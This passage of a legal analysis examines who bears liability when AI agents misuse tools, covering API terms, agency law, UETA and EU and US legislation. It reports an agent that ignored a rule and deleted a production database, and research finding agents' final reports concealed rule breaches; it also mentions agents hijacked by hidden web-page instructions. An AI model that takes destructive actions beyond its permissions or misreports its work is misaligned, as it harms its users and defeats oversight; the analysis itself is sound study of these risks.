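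The old objection applies in full again when a warning triggers a prompt for a person. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts asked about every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. Across 25 applications, the share of host and destructive-tool combinations with no approval step would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But among tools that only looked dangerous, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People who have to approve that many harmless calls will probably stop reading the prompts.

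Precise information reduces this problem. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that asks for approval according to how reversible an action is. In recorded sessions, it stopped the relevant action in all 29 runs that contained an attack, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes stopped it in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Software can also check a numerical limit without showing anything to the model or the user, so a provider can declare many such limits without overwarning.

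### A warning claim and a design claim for PocketOS

PocketOS could complain about two missing warnings, one to its agent and one to Crane. The claim about the agent is weak. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, so a clearer sentence in the developer guide would not have reached it. It had also disregarded a standing rule about destructive git commands, so it might have ignored a warning from Railway too, though that does not prove it would have ignored a specific message from the API.

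An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence. In *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), an agent reported in its final message that it could not perform a request, but the log showed it had opened a restricted file without the required approval. Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often left out the rule they had broken. A court should rely on the session log instead and, if the model is still available, consider replaying the session.

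The claim about Crane is stronger, because it concerns a person reading a warning when Railway issued the token. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. A Missouri court would presume this unless Railway proved otherwise. A California court would want evidence, such as how PocketOS handled other credentials it knew were powerful.

A design claim depends much less on what anyone would have read. The more often agents ignore text, the weaker the case for relying on it to protect a production database. Abdelwahab wrote after the deletion that an agent's interpretation of a task "can drift" and that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going. PocketOS could cite this as Railway's own explanation of why agents need more than instructions, but it would still have to show that Railway could have foreseen the danger before April.

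PocketOS would also have an example of a safer design in Railway's own dashboard, which had a 48-hour undo window. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, well within that window. Railway later extended the window to the API, which shows that the change was feasible. American federal courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of a defect, but they may admit them to show feasibility if the company disputes it. That restriction does not apply to the dashboard's window, because it existed before the deletion.

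## API terms of service and whether an agent's reading binds its user

Railway would probably rely on its contract, whatever PocketOS could prove about warnings or design. Most APIs come with terms of service that customers accept when they sign up, and these usually settle who pays when something goes wrong. A provider can also argue that the terms already warned the customer. Both arguments are harder to make if an agent signed up or read the terms on the customer's behalf.

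### Three contracts compared

PocketOS's contract with Railway is not public. It may have been Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) or its standard *Terms of Service*, whose summary lists caps on damages, arbitration and a waiver of class actions.

The table compares the enterprise agreement and Railway's *Acceptable Use Policy* with two contracts from the payment company Stripe. The first (Stripe, 2025) is for businesses that take payments, and Stripe has since revised the accompanying terms for particular services. The second, Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 20 October 2026. It covers people who pay with Stripe's Link wallet and has a separate part on AI agents.

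| | Railway, enterprise customers | Stripe, businesses | Stripe, Link users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Follow the documentation, and do not evade usage or billing limits | Follow the documentation, and do not circumvent technical limits | Connect agents for personal use only, unless Stripe agrees otherwise |
| Banned uses | Unlawful activity, malware, cryptocurrency mining, reselling computing power | Fraud, household use, and types of business that Stripe has not approved | Whatever Stripe's acceptable use policy bans |
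| Automated agents | The customer answers for all its authorised users, including "agents" | Stripe may rely on any instruction given in the account | The user answers for a connected agent and must not give it the account's credentials |
| Warranties | "As is", except that Railway will not knowingly include harmful code | "As is" | "As is", subject to consumer law |
| Excluded losses | Lost data, revenue and profits, and indirect losses | Personal injury, property damage, lost data and profits | Lost business and profits, and losses Stripe could not have anticipated |
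| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater |
| Indemnities | The customer covers claims by outsiders that arise from its negligence or unauthorised use. Railway covers intellectual property claims. | The business covers losses from its use of Stripe, except where Stripe is at fault. Each side covers intellectual property claims. | The user releases Stripe from claims about merchants' goods |
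| Notice from the provider | Reasonable efforts to announce new terms and suspensions | Reasonable notice before a service loses important functions, with exceptions for security and legal reasons | Reasonable efforts to announce important changes to the terms |

Twilio, whose API sends text messages and makes calls, also caps each side's liability at twelve months' fees. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, counts this type of clause on 281 of 343 platforms in *Aggregate Liability Cap At Twelve Months Fees* (2026). Twilio's promise to indemnify its customers excludes free and test services, according to ConductAtlas' *Twilio Indemnification Excludes Free Services And Beta* (2026).

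Most of the duties to give notice concern the contract itself. Twilio, for example, promises in its *Terms of Service* to give 30 days' written notice of important changes to the terms, unless a change in the law or a telecoms company's requirements makes them necessary. Neither that promise nor those in the table would require a provider to tell customers that a command had turned out to be dangerous.

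Some terms include a safety limit. Google's terms for its mapping APIs have for years banned "high risk activities", meaning uses in which a failure could cause death or serious injury. The ban protects Google more than it informs anyone, because it doesn't describe how the maps might fail. The closest thing to a safety instruction in Railway's enterprise agreement is a requirement that customers make their own backups, because the service "is not intended to be the sole repository" of their data. Following this requirement would have helped Crane, but it doesn't mention that deleting a volume through the API also removes its backups from view.

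### Who answers for the agent

The word "agents" in Railway's agreement probably refers to people, since it comes after employees, consultants and contractors. If it includes AI agents, PocketOS would have had to put parts of the contract into its agent's instructions, an odd result, because the customer must make its authorised users aware of the provisions that apply to them. The definition may not matter much, though, because the enterprise agreement makes the customer liable for all uses "resulting from access provided by Railway", which seems broad enough to cover use by software that finds a valid token in a file.

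Vercel, another cloud hosting company, explicitly covers AI tools in its *Updates to legal terms*. A customer who gives an outside tool access to its account, for instance by giving it an API key, is responsible for what the tool does and any costs it incurs. PocketOS would have had a better argument against this wording, because nobody gave its agent the token. Cloudways, which hosts AI agents, makes its customers pay for any "runaway workflows" that use up credit with a model company.

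Stripe's terms for Link are the most detailed. A user who connects an agent authorises everything it buys, including unintended purchases and those caused by bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions. The only exception is for Stripe's own technical failures. Stripe warns users that agents sometimes misinterpret instructions or make unintended purchases, and advises them to check their transactions and disconnect an agent that makes a mistake. Disconnecting an agent does not cancel payments the user has already approved. The credential that lets a self-hosted agent read financial data lasts up to a year unless the user revokes it.

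Burgess (2026), a computer scientist, defends this allocation in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. Under Burgess's "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an offer in any chain of services decides whether to use it and so bears responsibility for that choice. Burgess argues that a user who accepts a tool's terms takes on responsibility for using it safely, which leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. Burgess concedes that people often accept such terms "with only half a thought in the distant past".

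The principle favours providers less than it first appears to. A tool is downstream of the agent because it receives the agent's requests, and Burgess accepts that the tool's configuration is then responsible for allowing access. Railway's API received the deletion command and could have refused it. The principle identifies the parties that could have refused, and there were several in the PocketOS incident.

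### What PocketOS could have recovered under the contract

If PocketOS had signed the enterprise agreement, Railway would have had to maintain "commercially reasonable" safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and alteration of customers' data. PocketOS could have argued that allowing deletion without confirmation fell short of that standard. But its only remedy for inadequate safeguards would have been to give Railway 30 days to correct them or produce a reasonable plan, and to end the contract if Railway did neither.

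In the agreement, Railway also promises to try to keep the service available 99.5 percent of the time. A three-day outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 90 percent, and the customer is due a credit for the full monthly fee when availability falls below 95 percent. To get the credit, PocketOS would have had to notify Railway within 72 hours and show that a defect had made the service unavailable. Railway could reply that the service was running normally and had carried out the request it received.

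To recover more, PocketOS would have to overcome two clauses. One excludes liability for lost business and for the loss or recovery of data. The other caps all other liability at the previous twelve months' payments, so a customer that paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. Neither clause applies to gross negligence, which California courts define as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. PocketOS could point out that Railway's support staff already knew the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard. Railway could answer that it kept off-site copies of every customer's data and used its own systems to recover PocketOS's. That looks like more than scant care, so both clauses would probably apply.

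If the rental companies had sued Railway, Railway could have asked PocketOS to cover the claim under the contract, arguing that PocketOS had negligently left a powerful token in an unrelated file.

### What terms cannot do

Terms of service divide losses between the companies that agreed to them but do not bind injured third parties. If a hotplate burns a chemist, the laboratory's acceptance of the manufacturer's terms does not limit the chemist's claim or require the chemist to arbitrate.

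The terms may still determine who ultimately pays. If they contain an indemnity like Stripe's, the maker could compensate the chemist and then try to recover the money from the laboratory, though it could recover only what the laboratory is able to pay. Stripe's indemnity does not apply to the extent that Stripe's own negligence caused the loss. Under a similar exception, a maker that had negligently failed to warn would have to bear at least part of the cost.

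Courts refuse to enforce some exclusions even between the parties. The rules are strictest for personal injury:

- **Defective products.** Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a disclaimer does not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to people.
- **Services the public depends on.** In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital made a patient sign away any claim for negligence before it would admit him. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid because the hospital offered an essential service and patients had no real power to bargain.
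- **Gross negligence.** In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl had drowned at a city's summer camp after her mother signed a release. The same court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence.

Other countries have similar limits. A British business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the European directive bars contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Stripe's exclusion of personal injury applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by Law", so it may have little effect in many cases.

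For financial losses between businesses, though, courts usually enforce the contract. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a maker of barbecue sauce accused its manufacturer of deliberately undermining its business with a supermarket chain. The California Supreme Court confirmed one firm limit: a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though parties may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. That rule would not have helped PocketOS, because nothing suggests that Railway meant to harm it.

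### Why a clause makes a poor warning

The hotplate's maker might put its most important instruction to customers, not to heat solvents unless a fume hood is running, in clause 14 of its API terms. After a fire, the maker could argue both that the laboratory broke the contract and that the clause was a warning.

The first argument may help the maker against the laboratory, but it does not defeat the chemist's claim, because the duty to warn covers foreseeable misuse. A maker that sells a hotplate to chemists can foresee that they will heat solvents.

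The second argument is weaker. Courts consider whether a warning is specific and prominent, and one sentence among pages about fees and governing law is hardly prominent. The timing is also poor, because someone in purchasing may accept the terms years before a chemist connects an agent, and neither the chemist nor the agent has any reason to read them.

Contracts can also treat a message as received when nobody has seen it. Under Stripe's agreement with businesses, a communication counts as received once Stripe posts it on its website or dashboard, and customers are responsible for checking for new terms. That may work for fee changes, but a safety warning has to reach someone who can prevent the harm, and treating it as received does not ensure that it does.

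An encouraging set-up guide can weaken such a clause further, just as a drug company's promotion can cancel out its warnings. Railway, for example, invites customers in its documentation to set up the platform for AI coding agents "in one step".

### Whether an agent can accept terms

So far a person has accepted the terms, but an agent can also open an account and tick the box to accept them. The main US law on acceptance by agents is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted.

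UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Section 14 provides that two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms, and that a program can also form a contract with an individual. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but in their commentary they anticipated programs that could act autonomously and left room for courts to adapt the definition.

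UETA's commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The word "agent" is misleading because UETA does not treat the program as a representative with legal powers of its own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made through electronic agents if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

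An agent can probably accept ordinary terms for its user. If a business tells an agent to find a text-messaging service and sign up for it, the instruction would be pointless if the agent's acceptance didn't bind the business. To avoid doubt, Stripe has Link users agree that their agent is an electronic agent under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and that its transactions bind them.

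The question is harder when an agent accepts terms its user would not have expected. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a test system when a hosting company asks it to agree to new terms with an unlimited indemnity, and it agrees so that it can continue. If a human employee had agreed, a court would ask whether the employee had authority to sign, or whether the employer had made it appear so. If the court treats the software as only a tool, it has nobody whose authority it can examine, and the user might be bound by anything the agent clicked.

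UETA offers little protection against this. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. It was written for cases like ordering 100 books instead of 10, and it does not cover mistakes by the individual's own agent. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, but regretting a bad bargain is usually not enough to invoke it.

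The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with such surprises more directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries can adopt as their own law. Parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under that rule, a hosting company that slipped an unlimited indemnity into a prompt meant for agents would have difficulty relying on an agent's acceptance. A company would not face that difficulty merely because a careless agent accepted the terms on its ordinary sign-up page.

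American courts require reasonable notice of online terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type. An agent that reads the page's text can find grey type as easily as black, so it could notice terms that its user would miss. No settled rule determines whether a court should judge the notice by what the agent would notice or by what the user would.

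In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used an automated program to query a database of website owners every day so that it could sell them services. Each reply included restrictions on using the data. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them because they came only after the data. The court compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price sign only after biting into it. That excuse might work on the first day, but not after repeated visits. Because Verio admitted that it knew of the restrictions, the court did not have to decide whether the program's receipt of them would have been enough to bind Verio.

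### Whether what an agent reads counts as its user's knowledge

That undecided point matters for warnings. If the hotplate's description includes a warning to use a fume hood and the model heats the solvent without one, the maker could argue that the laboratory had been warned because its agent had read the warning.

The argument would often succeed if the agent were human. Under section 5.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a notification given to an agent counts as given to the principal, the person the agent acts for, if the agent has actual or apparent authority to receive it. Under section 5.03, a fact that an agent knows, or has reason to know, counts as known to the principal if it is material to the agent's duties. For example, if a laboratory assistant read the hotplate's manual and ignored it, the laboratory could not easily claim ignorance.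 Exceptions include cases where the agent acts against the principal's interests.

One objection to treating a user as knowing what an AI agent has read is that software is not a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and has a duty to pass on important information, which is one of the main reasons the law treats the agent's knowledge as the principal's. A model has made no such agreement and has no such duty. It may also process a warning without reporting it, and a court can't call it as a witness to find out how it interpreted the warning.

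The Singapore Court of Appeal avoided attributing knowledge to software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market price, in B2C2's favour. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they resulted from a mistake. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing its trading program, and held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. That approach made sense because the program always did the same thing with the same input. It is much less useful for a language model, since nobody who trained or deployed the model decided in advance how it would respond to the hotplate's description.

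The maker can also reach the same conclusion without relying on agency law. Under section 15 of UETA, a person receives an electronic record when it enters a system that the person uses for receiving such records, in a form the system can process, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". A deployer that uses an agent to handle a supplier's messages might therefore receive a notice when it reaches the agent. But receiving a record does not mean knowing or understanding its contents, and section 15 does not make a tool description an adequate warning.

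The argument for treating an agent's reading as notice to its user is that a business should not escape notice by having software do work its employees used to do. Otherwise a company could connect agents to everything, make sure no employee read anything, and claim it was never warned. Counting the agent's reading would also give providers a reason to write better descriptions for models.

The case against treating an agent's reading as its deployer's knowledge is stronger where people could get hurt. Lee and colleagues found that agents often wrote down a rule and then broke it. If the agent's reading counted as the deployer's knowledge, a court would have to find that the deployer of each such agent had knowingly ignored the rule, although no person had ever seen it. Providers could also satisfy their duty by putting every warning where only models would find it. And even if the laboratory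 counted as warned, that would not mean the chemist had been warned.

Whether notice to an agent counts as notice to its deployer could sensibly depend on the kind of notice. If a deployer has chosen to let an agent handle orders and invoices, routine commercial notices sent to the agent should count. A warning about fire or permanent data loss should also reach a person, which MCP's confirmation requests make possible. The provider would then have a record that someone had seen the warning, and would not need to argue about whether the model had processed it.

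Railway publishes a short summary of its terms in Markdown, a plain text format that models read easily, and keeps the binding version on an ordinary web page. In the summary, it tells agents to consult the full text "before drawing any conclusion about rights and obligations". An agent that read only the summary would learn that damages are capped but not the amount of the cap. Railway has identified the authoritative version, but it also now expects software to read its contract, which makes it harder to dismiss the question of who is treated as knowing what the agent read.

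### Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's agent

Some providers would prefer to exclude other companies' agents. The Comet browser, made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, dates the public dispute to November 2025. Amazon sued, and a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from buying on Amazon while the case went on.

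The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. In their view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

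Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The lawsuit continued after the order was lifted, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

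In a preliminary ruling, the court found that Amazon would probably lose its claim against Perplexity under hacking laws, but it did not finally decide that claim. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reads too much into this ruling when it says that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". A provider can still rely on its contract. If a customer has agreed not to use agents, the provider may be able to close the account or sue for breach. It can also block agents by technical means if it can recognise them.

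The ruling also has a consequence for warnings. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) asks whether the user or the software is on a website when an assistant browses it. If it is the user, a provider could argue that the user was also there to receive any warnings the site displayed. But a user can be responsible for an assistant's visit to a site without having read the warnings on it.

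In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) examine who should control this kind of access. They model a user, an agent company and a platform that each invest before knowing how the others will behave. If the platform can exclude any agent, it can demand a share of the gains after the others have invested, so they invest too little. If the user can always bring an agent, the agent company spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

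Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, in which a platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards and may refuse the rest. The standards would include the user's explicit authorisation, records that others can audit, a way to revoke access, and compliance with rate limits. A provider's usage limits would then be conditions of entry. This arrangement does best in their simulations, but they chose the parameter values for illustration, so the results show how the argument works and not how large the benefit would be. Their model also supports giving the platform more control where the risks to outsiders are high, which would apply more to the hotplate than to a bookshop.

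### Banks and shared credentials

Banks have more reason than retailers to object when customers share their passwords. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they bear the losses if they give an AI agent their credentials.

American law gives that position considerable support. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, consumers who promptly report an unauthorised electronic transfer usually lose no more than $50. But a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer made it without authority. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. According to the official commentary, the exclusion applies even if the person exceeds the authority given.

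The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one, but this doesn't help the consumer much. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the company that runs the agent made it, the consumer had given that company access. Either way, the bank can argue that the consumer should bear the loss from an agent's mistake.

The consumer is in a better position if a criminal takes over the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. The criminal is a person to whom the consumer never gave access. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained access through fraud. The Act does not let consumers waive their rights under it, so a bank's warning cannot settle such a case by itself.

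Stripe's terms for Link, under which no transaction by a connected agent counts as unauthorised, have the same problem. Where the Act applies, that clause could not remove protection from a user whose agent a criminal had hijacked. The clause probably works for ordinary mistakes, though, and there it treats careful and careless users much the same. Someone who follows Stripe's rules and connects an agent through the official interface has better controls than someone who hands over a bank password, including the ability to cut off the agent without changing the password. But either user would have to pay if their agent misread an instruction and bought the wrong thing.

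## Laws and bills that reach tool providers

Regulation E helps decide who pays when an agent misuses a bank account, but it doesn't require the bank to explain how its interface handles an agent's commands. Few statutes require a similar explanation from a company that supplies only a tool. The most direct example, Article 25 of the EU AI Act, applies only when the tool becomes part of a high-risk AI system.

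### The written agreement under Article 25

The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the system provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market. The current text of Article 25(4), in the European Commission's *Article 25*, also covers any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. The supplier and the system provider must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply with the act.

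*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reads this as a general responsibility for any such supplier. A company that supplies only an API can therefore fall within Article 25(4). Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants and calls another firm's API to verify their degrees. The seller must manage the system's risks and tell employers how accurate the system is, so it needs to know how often the API is wrong and what the API returns when it finds no record.

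The recital behind the rule is less clear about tools that an agent calls while it works. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, lists purposes for suppliers' tools that include training, testing and evaluating models, integration into software, and "other aspects of model development". Of these, an API for verifying degrees fits at most "integration into software". But the article's wording is broader, and a recital cannot override it.

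Article 25(4) does not list the facts a supplier must disclose. The July 2026 amendment made a neighbouring paragraph more specific. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original system provider must help the new provider, which includes telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". A tool provider's duty to declare usage limits could use the same words. But the amended paragraph binds only companies that supplied an AI system, and they can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one.

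Under Article 25(4), the information goes to the system provider. The supplier does not have to publish it or give it to the deployer, the agent or anyone the agent might hurt.

The penalty for a supplier that refuses is also unclear. In the act as adopted in 2024, Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of certain articles, but Article 25 is not among them. It leaves it to member states to set other penalties for infringements by "operators", but the act's definition of that term does not include suppliers of tools. A supplier would feel more pressure from its customer, the system provider, which may have to choose another tool if it can't get the information. Once the two have signed an agreement, the system provider can also sue for breach of contract. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

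### The exception for open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Recital 89 only encourages them to document their work, for instance in data sheets.

A volunteer who publishes the code of an MCP server therefore owes system providers nothing under this rule. The rule is less clear for a company that publishes its MCP server as open source but charges for the API behind it. The company would probably still need an agreement about the API, because the open-source licence covers the server's code and not the hosted service. That is sensible, since the hazards of a command such as `volumeDelete` come from the API.

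### Why most agents' tools fall outside Article 25

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, lists the eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent that writes code or books flights normally falls under none of them. Critical infrastructure includes digital infrastructure, but only where the AI is a safety component, and PocketOS's coding agent was not one.

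The product route covers only AI that is a safety component of a product, or a product itself, under listed European legislation that requires an independent body to assess the product. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally excludes AI used only for convenience or automation, but it counts AI whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. An agent that heats solvents might therefore qualify.

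The hotplate would still qualify only if it needed an independent assessment for health or safety reasons. The amendment expressly excludes products that need one solely because of radio interference, so a Wi-Fi connection would not be enough. If a motorised stirrer makes the hotplate a machine, Article 25 would probably not apply either, because the Commission is not required to carry it over into the machinery rules.

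In practice, a written agreement also requires the system provider to know its suppliers, but a general agent may use whatever tools its deployer connects. A deployer can also become a system provider without realising it. If it changes the intended purpose of a general agent to ranking job applicants, for example, Article 25(1) treats it as the provider of a high-risk system. The deployer would then need agreements with its tools' suppliers, who may not know what the agent is doing.

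### The postponement

Article 25 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed it along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas of use and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model by those dates can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The provider of a recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the supplier agreement for some time, though frequent updates to the agent may shorten that period.

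### User information under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to more tool providers because its scope doesn't depend on whether a product uses AI. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A product includes any of the manufacturer's remote data processing that it needs to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore covers the networked hotplate and the maker's own cloud service for relaying commands.

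The act generally does not cover a cloud service sold by itself, so Railway's hosting API is probably not covered. The command-line program that customers install could be, perhaps together with the part of the API it needs.

Annex II requires manufacturers to tell users the product's intended purpose and "any known or foreseeable circumstance" of normal use or foreseeable misuse that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Manufacturers must also explain how to set up and use the product securely, how changes to it can affect data security, how to remove data from it, and when security support will end. Companies that will build the product into their own products must receive the information they need to comply with the act.

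The act comes close to imposing a duty to warn, but only about cybersecurity. Its definition of an incident does not require an attacker, so an agent that deletes a database with a stray API token might cause one. A manufacturer that could foresee this would have to tell users. The act covers less of the risk of a solvent fire. It would require the hotplate's maker to explain that anyone with the API token can turn on the heat, but not to mention the fume hood.

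The information must be clear, in a language users easily understand, and provided on paper or electronically. It doesn't have to be machine-readable, so a manual that no agent ever reads could comply.

Authorities can order a manufacturer to correct a breach and can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not give users compensation, though a court can consider a breach when deciding whether a product is defective under Directive 2024/2853. Incident reporting begins in September 2026, and most other duties, including those on user information, begin on 11 December 2027.

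### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue under national laws based on fault. The proposal would not have created liability without fault or any new duty of care. It would have changed two rules of evidence:

- **Disclosure.** A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached the duty of care in question.
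- **Causation.** A court could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant first had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, and that the system's output or failure caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the court also had to find the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

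The disclosure rule would not have applied to a company that supplied only a tool. The presumption might have applied, because its wording covered the fault of any defendant. Suppose national law had required the hotplate's maker to put a warning about vapour in the tool's description. A burned chemist could have argued that the missing warning probably influenced the agent's decision to heat the solvent, and the maker would have had to disprove it. This would have worked much like the heeding presumption, except that an agent would have been reading the warning. But the chemist would still have needed some other law to impose the duty to warn.

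The proposal would also have helped businesses, which cannot claim under Directive 2024/2853. A European company in PocketOS's position could have used the presumption wherever national law allowed it to recover the loss.

### The October 2026 debate over reviving it

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify European law. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether AI companies should be held responsible for the harm their models cause, and the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed.

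Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if one exploded at home. She asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament who led its work on the July amendment, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Parts of the act had not yet taken effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had taken a similar position in Dublin the week before. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that she repeatedly said the act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

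The division doesn't entirely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who also belongs to the centre-right, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

The AI Act can't fully replace liability rules, because it lets authorities regulate and fine companies but does not give an injured person a right to compensation. The phone charger is a poor example for the other side, because product liability already covers exploding chargers and will soon cover software throughout the Union. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more for losses that the product rules exclude, such as a company's deleted records. The speakers Stanciuc quotes were also arguing about companies that make AI, not those that supply its tools.

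### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, the proposal that comes closest to imposing a duty on tool providers is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems.

The bill defines an AI system as "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that meets two tests. First, it must be able to make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions for objectives set by a person or a machine. Second, it must use machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods" that affect or facilitate actions or decisions in real or virtual environments. Nearly any API could pass both tests. For example, Railway's API facilitates the deletion of a volume, and the hotplate's control software facilitates heating. A court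 might read the definition more narrowly, because the bill's findings describe AI systems as products that shift decision-making away from humans, which an ordinary delete command does not do.

A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for their own use or someone else's. If an API counts as an AI system, its provider is a developer. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system.

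Under section 101, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in providing adequate instructions or warnings and that failure caused harm. The bill uses the Third Restatement's test for a warning defect. An adequate warning gives an "ordinary user" enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use. The bill doesn't specify who the ordinary user is when software operates the product. A developer would not have to warn of an obvious risk, and the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left the developer's control. That timing is hard to apply to an API, which never leaves its provider's control.

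Three other parts of the bill would change the outcome for tool providers:

- **Financial loss.** The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would avoid the economic loss rule. But section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. PocketOS, as a company, could probably not sue, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".
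- **Contracts.** Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for the harm would be unenforceable. A cap of twelve months' fees would be open to challenge.
- **Stated uses.** A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misused the product contrary to its intended use and so caused harm. If the developer states no intended use, a court would infer one from the product's market and how the developer distributes it. The hotplate's maker would therefore have a reason to declare that nobody may run the plate without a fume hood, since a laboratory that knowingly did so could share the liability.

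A court would have to dismiss a claim against a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the product, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. Government lawyers could also seek court orders, and the federal Attorney General could seek civil penalties.

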